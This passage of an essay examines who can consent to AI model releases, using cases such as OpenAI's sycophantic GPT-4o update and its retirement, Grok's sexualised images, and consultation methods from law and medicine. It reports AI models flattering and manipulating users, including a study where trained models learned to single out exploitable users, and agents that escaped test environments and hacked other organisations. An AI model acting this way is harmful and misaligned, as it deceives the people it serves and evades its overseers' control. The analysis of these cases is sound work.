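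The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone. OpenAI had not built a test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh these impressions against good results. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. The new version's responses flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

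Unlike the USC library project, OpenAI had suspicious testers, but they had no veto. The company has since promised to block launches over problems such as deception or personality even when A/B tests look good. This strengthens the testers' position, though OpenAI still decides whether to launch.

A small test can easily miss a rare harm. Suppose 1,000 people try an update that seriously harms one user in 10,000. The test has a 90 percent chance of including none of the people the update would harm. OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. The update in this example would seriously harm 50,000 of them.

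A larger test would fix that only if the people harmed gave bad ratings, and they may not. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Those who got a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

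The experiments measured people's intentions, so they don't prove that anyone later regretted the advice, and some participants may have been in the right. But they show that ratings can rise while the advice gets worse by a standard many users would accept on reflection. People usually rate advice before they find out what happens when they follow it.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) describes a worse problem. Marcus Williams and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when 2 percent or less of these users could be manipulated into giving good ratings, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everybody else. Real users may be harder to exploit than simulated ones, but a company that looked only at average ratings, or at a random sample of conversations, could easily miss such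 manipulation.

Companies also measure how often people return. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that a model selected this way might teach people less in each session so that they have to come back. According to the post, A/B testing had probably not done much of this so far, since each test gives only one bit of information, whether to adopt the update. Training directly on ratings, as OpenAI did in April, gives users' reactions much more influence over the model.

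### Staying with the product

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people let down by an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. If leaving is easy, a user who stays is probably satisfied, and the threat of losing users works as a weak veto. Subscribers also commit to paying perhaps $20 a month.

But leaving a chatbot can be hard even when a rival product is free. People build up a history with it, learn how to phrase their requests, and organise their work around how it behaves. They may stay because they dread starting again.

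When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it found out how much its older models mattered to some users. GPT-4o and several others disappeared from each ChatGPT account as soon as the account received GPT-5. Willison (2025) pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that there was no deprecation period. GPT-5 was meant partly to spare people from choosing between confusingly named models. Many had never switched from GPT-4o, the default, and so had missed a year of improvements.

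OpenAI's launch demonstrations for GPT-5 stressed better programming and fewer invented facts, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026). Many of the people who complained cared about other things. One Reddit user quoted by Willison relied on GPT-4o for creative collaboration and "emotional nuance", and found GPT-5 different enough to disrupt their work. Others were grieving, including a user quoted by Roytburg (2025) in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* who said they had lost their "only friend overnight with no warning".

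Some users announced that they had cancelled their subscriptions (TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*). The day after GPT-5 launched, Sam Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. He admitted that OpenAI had underestimated how much some of GPT-4o's qualities mattered to people, "even if GPT-5 performs better in most ways" (Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*).

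In Boehm's terms, OpenAI had not elicited these win conditions before it committed everyone to the change. It had a hint of them, because after the April episode it had written that people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier. It also had a reason not to preserve everything people liked, since by its own account GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. But removing the model overnight was a poor way to treat people who depended on it.

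Users had some power to block the removal of GPT-4o, but only if they paid for a subscription. People on the free plan had nothing to cancel and did not get the model back.

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English posts from the first nine days of the #Keep4o protest. About 13 percent described depending on the model for work or other practical tasks, and 27 percent described an emotional attachment to it. Claims about users' rights appeared in 28 percent of the posts that mentioned losing a choice, compared with 15 percent of other posts, and in 52 percent of the 31 posts that used "forced" or similar language. The 1,482 posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who write "forced" may also be more inclined to talk about rights. But the pattern fits the idea that many users objected to how OpenAI had made the decision as well as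 to the decision itself.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covered a longer period, with 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the posts that made a specific demand, 46 percent wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and 42 percent wanted access to GPT-4o. Only about 1 percent asked for compensation or another remedy. These percentages are rough because a language model sorted the posts, and Wu had not yet compared its sorting of the demands with that of human coders.

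### How GPT-4o was finally retired

When Altman restored GPT-4o, he promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed it again. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later. Its reasons were that users' feedback had shaped the newer GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offered a choice of tones and more support for creative work, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day.

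The protesters disputed what that number meant. They argued in one petition that ChatGPT had for months switched people to GPT-5 automatically, so anyone who wanted GPT-4o had to switch back by hand, and that free users could not select it at all (量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026)). The objection is fair. If one user in 20 had been able to choose GPT-4o, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those with a choice, though that is still a small minority. But the same objection applies to GPT-4o's earlier popularity, much of which came from being the default, so usage is poor evidence of approval in both cases.

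This time OpenAI did not give way. A petition to keep the model had 23,930 signatures by October 2026, and about 30 people held a vigil outside the company's headquarters in February, bringing several hundred paper cranes. The protesters probably had less power than in August because most users had already moved to newer models, and many of those who had wanted a warmer style could now choose one. Several families had also sued OpenAI, some alleging that GPT-4o manipulated users' emotions over long conversations. OpenAI didn't cite the lawsuits as a reason, but they can't have made the company more willing to keep the model.

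Different customers got different treatment:

| Who lost GPT-4o | Date | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT users, first removal | 7 August 2025 | None |
| ChatGPT users, final removal | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| Businesses and universities, in chatbots they had customised | 3 April 2026 | Seven weeks longer than other users |
| Developers who build their own software on the model | 14 January 2027 | Three months |

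Even the developers had grounds for complaint. In its deprecation policy, OpenAI promises them at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or legal compliance requires a faster timetable. One developer started a thread on OpenAI's community forum about the January shutdown "without required notice". Still, organisations that depended on GPT-4o generally had longer to prepare than individuals who did.

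By July 2026 some of the protesters were asking only that OpenAI not delete the model. Anthropic had promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of every model it has released publicly for as long as the company exists. Such a promise lets the company bring back a model it should not have retired, but it gives users no say in the decision to retire it.

### Trial before commitment

Boehm argued for prototypes because he expected users to know what they wanted when they saw it. Many of OpenAI's users seem to have learned what they valued in GPT-4o only after using GPT-5.

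OpenAI could have offered GPT-5 alongside the old model for a month and asked people who switched back why. It might not have needed the whole month. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), which tracked how Reddit users reacted to new releases, found that reactions to GPT-5 in roughly the first nine days correlated strongly with those over the longer period (r = 0.78). People who post on Reddit are not typical users, but these were the kind of complaints that made Altman change course.

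The April episode is a problem for this proposal, because users tried that update first and liked it. But the two failures were different. People who had used GPT-4o for a year could tell that GPT-5 lacked something. Those who tried the sycophantic update enjoyed it, and its faults would have shown up mainly in what they did afterwards. OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

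So a trial is good at catching faults that users dislike but bad at catching those they enjoy. To catch the faults users enjoy, a developer could ask people some weeks later whether the advice had turned out well. It would also need testers willing to give a low rating to a model they find charming. The optional "alpha" phase that OpenAI planned after April may not supply such testers, because volunteers for early access are likely to be enthusiasts.

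During longer trials, people become attached to the model. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. If so, their support comes partly from the design they are supposed to be judging. A developer should still take their loss seriously, because someone whose writing routine has collapsed has lost something real, whatever made them fond of the model. But their wish to keep it is weak evidence that releasing it was a good idea.

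### Users who cannot consent

A 13-year-old can accept terms, use a model every evening and give it a thumbs-up as easily as an adult can. We don't normally treat a child's agreement as permission for anything risky, so a parent usually acts as proxy. Parents largely meet Pitkin's conditions, since the law authorises them and they generally know and care about their child's interests. But a parent who never sees the conversations has little information for judging the model.

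American officials began to act on this in September 2025, when the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into chatbots' effects on children, and in October a Senate bill proposed banning AI companions for minors (Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*). On 1 June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging among other things that the company had collected children's data without their parents' consent (The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*). In October eight more states filed their own suits. Their central claim was that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust and then abused that trust (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

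OpenAI's answer relies on guessing who is a child. In a statement quoted in Sky News' *Florida becomes first state to sue OpenAI* (2026), the company said that it predicts users' ages, gives the more protective version to anyone it is unsure about, and offers parents tools to monitor their children's use. In August 2026 it added ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards and parental controls. These tools make parents better proxies only if the parents know about them and use them.

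Two states have relied less on parents. Under a California law of September 2026, chatbot developers must work out how their products could harm children and explain what they have done to remove those dangers. They must also undergo an audit by an independent body. New York's law, signed on 28 October, bans a dozen kinds of chatbot behaviour with anyone under 18. The state attorney general can sue developers that break the law, and the penalties can include shutting the chatbot down (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

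In effect, New York has taken certain harms out of the negotiation, as Gotterbarn wanted. The banned behaviours include encouraging self-harm, pretending to be human, and "flattery or sycophancy", the fault that users' good ratings had helped to hide in April 2025. From January 2027, even a New York teenager who loves flattery cannot make it acceptable by agreeing to it. *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026) noted that the law leaves unclear where encouragement becomes flattery, and that adults who want the restricted features may have to prove their age. A cautious company might make its chatbot colder with every teenager, including those who would benefit from encouragement.

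Age checks can't identify adults who are in no state to judge how a chatbot is affecting them. Altman told reporters in August 2025 that "way under" 1 percent of users had an unhealthy relationship with ChatGPT. It had 700 million weekly users at the time, so even a tenth of 1 percent would be 700,000 people, some of whom would deny that anything was wrong.

In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT might switch to another model when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics, regardless of which model the user had chosen. This may well have protected some people in a crisis, but it also overrode the choice of people who were merely sad. In about a fifth of the posts in which Wu found a specific demand, users opposed this or similar interventions.

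## Who can speak for people who never use the model?

Third parties, who neither build, buy nor use a model, can lose from a deal that suits everyone else. They can't opt out as a dissatisfied user can, and they may not know the model exists. Suppose a developer earns $2 million from a hiring tool, the employers who buy it save $3 million, and the recruiters who use it escape tedious work that they would have paid $1 million to avoid. The tool also wrongly rejects 1,000 applicants, who lose $10,000 each. The developer, employers and recruiters would all approve the release because each group gains, but their combined gain of $6 million is less than the applicants' loss of $10 million.

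If repairing the tool cost $500,000, the applicants could in principle pool $500 each and still gain far more than they spent. But they don't know one another, and most don't know that a model turned them down. This would also make the victims pay for the repair, as in Buchanan and Tullock's example of factory smoke.

### Consent first, or payment afterwards

In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972), the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed distinguished two main ways the law protects what people are entitled to. Under a *property rule*, which protects a house, anyone who wants to take something from you must first get your consent, at a price you accept. Under a *liability rule*, which applies to a dented car, they can go ahead without asking but must pay what a court or other public body decides the loss was worth. Calabresi and Melamed added that the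 law sometimes forbids a deal even when both sides want it, as with selling yourself into slavery. New York's ban on flattering teenagers is a mild example.

A property rule gives third parties something close to a sign-off, while a liability rule lets the developer proceed without their consent but requires it to compensate them for harm. Calabresi and Melamed thought liability rules suited accidents, because under a property rule a driver would have to find everyone she might injure and agree on a price for each injury before setting off. A developer releasing a general-purpose model has the same difficulty with far more people.

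A liability rule can still change the approval decision. If the developer and its customers had to compensate the applicants for their $10 million loss, their own $5 million gain would become a $5 million loss, and they would repair the tool even if nobody represented the applicants. But this works only if the applicants collect. If only one in 50 finds out, sues and wins, the developer and its customers can expect to pay $200,000, which is less than the $500,000 repair.

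The court's price can also be too low, since some people wouldn't have sold at any price a court would set. Calabresi and Melamed used theft to explain why the law often requires consent. If a thief only had to pay the market value of what he stole, he could turn every property rule into a liability rule by taking first and paying later, so the criminal law adds a penalty.

### Grok and other people's photographs

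In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, its built-in chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The total covers every photorealistic sexualised image, so some may have shown people who had agreed or who did not exist.

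The user who typed the request got a picture, and X got the traffic. The person in the photograph may only have posted a holiday snap years earlier.

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January | xAI | Limited image requests on X to paying subscribers |
| 10 and 11 January | Indonesia, then Malaysia | Blocked Grok temporarily |
| 12 January | Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator | Opened a formal investigation of X |
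| 14 January | California's attorney general | Opened an investigation of xAI |
| 14 January | X | Said it had stopped Grok from putting real people into revealing clothing |
| 26 January | European Commission | Opened formal proceedings against X under its law on online platforms |

The company's first response focused on its users. Paying subscribers are easier to trace, but the person in the photograph had no more say than before. After X's announcement on 14 January, Reuters reporters who tested Grok could still sometimes get it to produce such images.

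This was very fast for regulation. X announced its restriction 16 days after 29 December, when the campaigners' count starts. Governments could act because anyone could see the images and many countries already had laws against sexual images of children or of adults who had not consented. But every outside measure came after the harm. The national blocks also left a gap, since they kept Indonesians from using Grok but did not stop someone in Texas from using it on an Indonesian woman's photograph.

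A property rule suits sexualised images better than most other harms from AI. Each image shows a particular person, and the developer can protect these people without contacting them by making the model refuse unless the subject has agreed. One person's refusal leaves everyone else free to use the product, so the arithmetic that rules out unanimous approval doesn't apply. In February 2026 Britain brought into force a law that makes it a crime to create an intimate image of an adult without consent.

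The same approach helps the job applicant much less. She could refuse to let a model read her application, but refusing helps her only if the employer will have a person read it instead.

One woman sued xAI in New York over pictures of herself, to which she was a third party. The company countersued, arguing that X's terms of service required her to bring the case in Texas.

### The authors' settlement with Anthropic

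Authors start from a stronger position than most third parties because copyright is, at least on paper, a property rule, which means that nobody may copy a book without permission unless an exception applies. In August 2024 three writers sued Anthropic for copying books to train Claude. In June 2025 the federal judge William Alsup ruled that training on books Anthropic had bought was fair use, an exception that requires neither consent nor payment. He also ruled that the exception did not cover the more than 7 million pirated copies the company had downloaded to build a permanent library.

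In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 works, and to destroy the pirated files. The authors' leverage came mostly from the damages set by American copyright law. A court can award at least $750 per work without proof of what the author lost, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For 480,000 works, that is $360 million to $72 billion, and few companies would risk the higher figure at trial.

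The outcome looks like a liability rule applied to people who had supposedly held a veto. Anthropic took the books first and paid later, and Claude stayed on the market. The price, four times the statutory minimum, may well deter other developers from using pirated libraries. But under Alsup's ruling, they have a cheaper option, which is to buy one copy of each book and scan it. A novelist who objects to training at any price cannot refuse under his reasoning, though other judges may disagree.

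Authors also did not share this leverage equally. The settlement covered only books registered with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication, and many authors, especially foreign ones, had never had a reason to register. Authors who qualified could choose to leave the settlement and sue alone. Rejected job applicants have no similar register or fixed payment to rely on.

### When testing does the harm

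Boehm's last milestone comes just before a system goes into operation, which is early enough only if the system can do little damage until then. In two incidents in the summer of 2026, AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, got out of the environments in which OpenAI and Anthropic were testing them and hacked other organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, and that an Anthropic model attacked three organisations. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) called the Hugging Face breach inadvertent and reported that OpenAI admitted it could have reacted sooner to prevent it.

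A property rule normally governs this kind of intrusion too. Security firms that break into a company's systems to test its defences get the company's permission first. OpenAI could not have asked Hugging Face for permission, since it did not expect its agents to go there. So the useful question for a reviewer is whether the agents can get out of the test environment at all. Somebody has to ask it before the test begins, because a release review comes too late.

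The European Commission's AI Office first responded with questions. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the office reportedly found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

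In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc reported that Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission had not opened a case five months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, whereas Ofcom had opened its case against X within about two weeks of the first wave of images. The comparison is a little unfair, because anyone could look at Grok's images, but investigators need the developers' records to work out what an agent did and why.

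It is also unclear whether the AI Act applies. The Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that this puts testing before release out of the Commission's reach. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the same doubt about models that escape a test. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The lawyers may be right about the text, but research is usually exempted because it stays in the laboratory, and the research in these incidents did not.

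Even a successful case would do little for the organisations that the agents hacked. The Commission can fine a developer, but the fine does not compensate those organisations, which have to negotiate or sue to recover their losses.

### A weakness the developers could not announce

A developer that hasn't consulted the people affected should usually at least tell them, but in December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had a good reason not to. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI wrote in a joint statement that the weaknesses had always existed and were not an immediate threat to the public. The companies named no algorithm and withheld their methods. They had told the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when".

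Almost everybody who banks or sends messages online is an affected party here, and so are the criminals who want to read those messages. An announcement detailed enough for users to judge the risk would also help criminals exploit it. Asking for consent would do more harm than good, because nobody could give informed consent without learning the secret. Liability would not work well either, since the victim of a broken cipher may never find out how the thief got in.

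Security researchers who find an ordinary software flaw customarily tell the maker privately, give it perhaps 90 days to issue a repair, and then publish. But no single company maintains the internet's cryptography, and replacing it takes years. A repair also cannot protect messages that somebody has already intercepted and stored.

The companies urged everyone, without saying why, to move to the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. A hospital can follow that advice without knowing which of its systems is vulnerable, but it can't tell which to replace first. Anthropic and OpenAI, which do know, plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, and the critical ones earlier.

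Partial disclosure also caused confusion. On 2 December, three US government bodies said there was no immediate and widespread threat, but one of them, the National Security Agency (NSA), issued its own notice the same day calling the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets.

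The US government was in effect a proxy for every internet user. It had the knowledge and the means to organise a response. American voters can remove it, but a bank in Nairobi, whose interests may differ, can't. The NSA protects American communications but also intercepts foreign ones, so a weakness in other countries' encryption could be valuable to it. Dulany saw the same kind of conflict in Parliament's claim to represent the American colonists. Nothing suggests that the NSA exploited the discoveries against foreign encryption, and it publicly urged people to switch. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026) that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government briefed, also confirmed that the finding was valid. A check by a second government has some value, though Britain is hardly neutral.

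### Rights assessments under the EU's AI Act

The people in these four cases had no part in the decisions that affected them. Some laws and standards try to bring such people in beforehand. The AI Act's version is the *fundamental rights impact assessment*, which certain organisations must carry out before they first use an AI system that the act classes as high-risk. The organisation has to describe:

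- how it will use the system, for how long and how often;
- which kinds of people the system is likely to affect, and what specific harms they might suffer;
- how humans will oversee it;
- what happens if the harms occur, including how people can complain.

The duty falls on the customer rather than the developer. This makes sense for general-purpose models because the customer knows whom it will use the model on.

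Most employers are exempt from the assessment. It is compulsory for public bodies and for private companies that provide public services. Other companies must do one only if they use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Hiring is on the act's high-risk list, so a city council that screens applicants with AI has to assess the effect on their rights, but a supermarket chain using the same tool does not. The supermarket must still tell applicants that it uses the system, and those it turns down may be able to demand an explanation.

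Affected people cannot refuse anything under this procedure. The act's preamble suggests involving their representatives "where appropriate", but the article doesn't require it. The organisation must notify a national authority of its results but does not need its permission, though the authority can use its other powers to act against a dangerous system. The EU's older data protection law is stricter. It requires a company whose assessment finds a high risk that it cannot reduce to consult the regulator before it starts.

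No one can yet say whether these assessments change decisions. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but that year the EU's legislators agreed to postpone this part of the act until 2 December 2027. I doubt that a form an organisation fills in about itself will stop many projects, though having to name the people at risk may prompt some fixes.

### Indirect stakeholders in IEEE 7000

IEEE 7000, a voluntary engineering standard from 2021 for dealing with ethical concerns during system design, comes closer than the AI Act to including outsiders in the process. Spiekermann and Winkler (2020) described its method in *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* while the standard was still in draft. They required teams to design a system together with representatives of both direct stakeholders, who use or buy it, and indirect stakeholders, whom it affects although they rarely or never use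 it. Indirect stakeholders can include neighbourhoods, animals and future generations. They also wanted some representatives who are critical of the system, and some from each region of the world where it will operate.

Their main example was a start-up that let patients consult a doctor by video and then referred them to highly rated specialists. The 20 stakeholders they listed included indirect ones, such as young doctors who had not yet built the reputation needed for a good rating. Much like the job applicant, these doctors could lose work because of a ranking they don't use. Boehm's theorem would not cover them unless they could make the service fail.

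The representatives answer three questions about large-scale use of the system: which human, social and economic values it would help or harm, how it would affect people's character in the long run, and which of the representatives' own principles it would threaten. A specialist called a Value Lead guides the process. The team groups the answers into "core values" such as privacy, then uses law and philosophy to fill gaps, because people's first reactions rarely cover everything. The team then turns each value into requirements and looks for threats to them, much as Boehm's teams looked for risks.

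In the process that Spiekermann and Winkler (2022) describe in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, executives and stakeholder representatives rank values by their importance to the organisation, using seven criteria. One is that stakeholders agree that the system is good for society and avoids unnecessary harm, and another is that the organisation does not use people merely as a means. Read strictly, the first of these would give the young doctors a veto, but it is only used to rank values, and the organisation chose to adopt the standard and can stop using it. If the doctors refused to agree, they would have nobody to appeal to.

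The evidence for the method comes from its inventors, including Spiekermann, who helped start the standard and was vice-chair of the group that wrote it. In three case studies, each stakeholder identified an average of 16 to 19 values. For a telemedicine start-up, students found 54 distinct ways the platform could violate values and 63 values it could promote. The method reportedly detected ten times as many potential harms as ordinary development. These results are good evidence that the method produces longer lists of values and harms, but they don't show that it changes decisions.

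There is less evidence about what companies did with the lists, and it is mixed. The chief technology officer of Yoma, a UNICEF platform, said the method would bring an "80–85% change in terms of how you design a system" and that he would use it again. But at a telemedicine company, the business purpose was already fixed when the exercise began, and managers were reluctant to change it. A frontier developer that consulted third parties after training a model would probably behave like the telemedicine company.

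The method also depends on knowing where people will use the system. In one exercise, students who had read a list of common values concluded that privacy was the main issue with a shop's location-tracking app. Other students visited the shop and talked to its elderly customers, who cared more about getting help quickly. The sales assistants whom the app would summon might have named a different concern. An employer buying a hiring tool could do this kind of fieldwork, but the developer of the underlying model has no single site to visit.

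### Research on patients who cannot be asked

Since 1996, American medicine has had a formal procedure for testing emergency treatments on patients who cannot consent. A patient whose heart has stopped, for example, cannot agree to join a trial, and there may be no time to find a relative. eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research* (21 CFR 50.24) allows such a trial only if an ethics committee called an institutional review board finds that it meets strict conditions. The patients must be in a life-threatening situation for which existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory. Researchers must have no feasible way to get consent, or to identify in advance who will need treatment. The trial must also offer the patients a prospect of direct benefit.

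Few AI releases would pass that last test, just as few would meet the conditions for operating on an unconscious patient. AI developers could more easily adopt the rule's additional protections. Before the trial, researchers must consult representatives of the communities where it will take place and from which the patients will come, and publicly disclose its plans, risks and expected benefits. An independent committee monitors the data during the trial, and researchers must publish the results afterwards.

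Several parties can refuse, at different times:

| Who | When | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Review board | Before the trial | Reject it |
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Before or during the trial | Halt it |
| Patient's legal representative | Before treatment, if there is time to reach them | Refuse consent |
| Family member | Before treatment, if no representative is available | Object |
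| Patient | After recovering enough to decide | Withdraw |
| Community | Before the trial | Advise the board |

A board that rejects a trial under the rule must explain why in writing. The sponsor must then send the explanation to the FDA and to any other board it asks to review the same trial or an equivalent one. This makes it harder for sponsors to shop around for a lenient board. An AI developer whose outside reviewer objects has no general duty to warn the next reviewer.

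The community, by contrast, is consulted but cannot veto the trial. FDA's *Exception from Informed Consent Requirements for Emergency Research* (2011) advises that consultation is not "community consent" and cannot replace an individual's permission. If a community raises strenuous objections, the board may decide that the trial should not run there. The FDA also warns boards not to treat low attendance at a meeting as a lack of objections, and does not accept a legal notice alone as public disclosure. It suggests that researchers find the right community by looking at what the last 50 to 100 patients who came in with the condition have in common. An employer could do the same with the last 100 people it rejected.

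A recent trial shows how much work community consultation and public disclosure can take. It compared two common sedatives, ketamine and etomidate, in 2,365 critically ill patients who needed a breathing tube. *Community consultation and public disclosure for the Randomized Trial of Sedative Choice* (Lewis, Israel and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff surveyed 789 patients and relatives in waiting rooms. Another 82 people attended small discussion groups, and 156 went to town halls. Online advertisements received more than 1.2 million views. The consultation and publicity took an average of 139 staff hours and cost about $18,822 at each site, excluding the coordinating centre's costs. They took a year at the first hospital, longer than the gap between many AI releases.

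About 92 percent of those surveyed accepted the lack of consent or were indifferent to it. Feedback from the small discussion groups led the researchers to revise documents for patients and change how they described the trial and trained staff to approach families. These changes concerned how to run the trial rather than whether to run it. Doctors already used both drugs routinely, so the trial added little risk, and people may have had little reason to oppose it.

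The wider record of consultation is hard to judge, partly because the FDA encourages researchers and boards to evaluate whether their consultations work but does not require it. *Clinical research without consent in adults in the emergency setting*, a review of patients' and the public's views, describes deterring researchers from planning unpopular trials as an assumed benefit of consultation. Any trials prevented this way would not appear in the published results. Researchers may also hold meetings for show. *The ethical value of consulting community members in non-emergency trials* acknowledges that this can lend "a veneer of acceptability" to a trial the community would not accept, but still defends consultation as a worthwhile norm.

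*Public Approval of Exception From Informed Consent in Emergency Clinical Trials* reports that the FDA had granted more than 40 exceptions over two decades, for trials that enrolled more than 45,000 patients. In the surveys it reviewed from earlier trials, 86.5 percent of respondents approved of including their community in such a trial, but only 73 percent approved of being enrolled themselves. A developer should likewise expect more approval if it asks people whether a model is good for society than if it asks whether an employer may use it on them.

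Approval was also lower in groups with more African American and male respondents, and the surveys included fewer of these people than the trials later enrolled. The consultations therefore included too few of the people most likely to object and to become subjects. Choosing respondents at random from the affected population would partly correct this, provided those chosen agreed to take part.

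## Can panels of ordinary people stand in for the public?

Citizen panels are a common way to consult the public on questions too complicated for a survey. The organisers draw members by lot, usually adjusting the draw so that the panel matches the population in traits such as age, income and region. They brief the members with material that people on different sides have checked, and let them question experts. The members then discuss the question in small groups and finish by voting or agreeing on recommendations. A *citizens' assembly* does this with perhaps 40 to 150 people over several weekends. In a *deliberative poll*, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, the organisers ask a larger sample the same questions before and after the discussion to measure how far people's views moved.

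A panel is supposed to show what the public would think if everyone had time to look into the matter. This is still hypothetical consent, so Dworkin's objection applies: people who were not on the panel have agreed to nothing. But a panel's conclusions can surprise its conveners more easily than those of an imagined negotiation behind a veil of ignorance.

In 2017 the South Korean government stopped work on two partly built nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, and asked a panel whether to finish them. President Moon Jae-in had campaigned against the reactors but promised to respect the answer. Of the 471 people who finished the process, 59.5 percent voted to resume construction, and the government did so. In the first survey, only a little over a third had favoured resuming, and about as many were undecided. The panel came close to Boehm's approval step, because the project had stopped for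 a review and members of the public could have ended it. No AI developer is known to have given a panel that much power.

### What a random sample misses

A sample of 1,000 people measures widely held opinions well. If half the population supports a rule, the sample's estimate will usually fall between 47 and 53 percent. The sample is much worse at finding small groups.

Suppose a model seriously harms a group that makes up 0.5 percent of the population, or about 1.3 million adults in the United States. A random sample of 1,000 people will contain five of them on average, and about one time in eight it will contain two or fewer. An assembly of 40 will contain none 82 percent of the time. These odds don't depend on how badly the model harms the group. If a sample of 1,000 contains five members of the group, and the model costs each of them $30,000 but is worth $100 to each of the other 995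 people, a panel voting in its members' own interests will approve it 995 to 5, even though the losses total $150,000 and the gains $99,500.

Discussion helps less than people might hope. If the 1,000 people split into 125 groups of eight, at least 120 groups will include no one the model has harmed.

Organisers can invite more members of a small group than its share of the population warrants. This gives the panel better information about the group, but organisers have to know which group to look for, and rejected applicants often don't know that a model was involved. The organisers must also decide how to count the extra votes. If they scale them back down to the group's true share, the five lose as before. If they don't, somebody has to judge how much extra weight the group's losses deserve, and the panel was supposed to make that judgment.

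Korea had a version of this problem because Ulsan, the city where the reactors are, has a little over 2 percent of the country's population. A strictly proportional panel of 471 would have had about ten members from Ulsan.

### A thousand Americans write rules for a chatbot

Anthropic trains Claude partly on a *constitution*, a written set of principles. In the original method, an AI grader used the principles to choose between two answers, and the model learned to produce answers like the ones the grader chose. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, let members of the public write a constitution and trained a model on it. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) reported the results in *Collective Constitutional AI*.

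A survey company selected 1,002 American adults to match the population in age, gender, income and geography. They used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements. Each person had to vote on 30 statements before adding any. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. They didn't discuss the statements with one another, so the process was closer to a survey that its respondents helped to write than to an assembly.

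Polis sorted the voters into two groups by how they voted. The researchers scored each statement by estimating the probability that a member of each group agreed with it and multiplying the two probabilities. The effective cut-off was 0.723. A statement with 90 percent support in one group and 85 percent in the other would score 0.765 and be included. The larger group was nearly twice the size of the smaller, so a statement with 95 percent support in the larger group and 60 percent in the smaller would have the support of about 83 percent of all voters. It would still be excluded, because its score would be 0.57.

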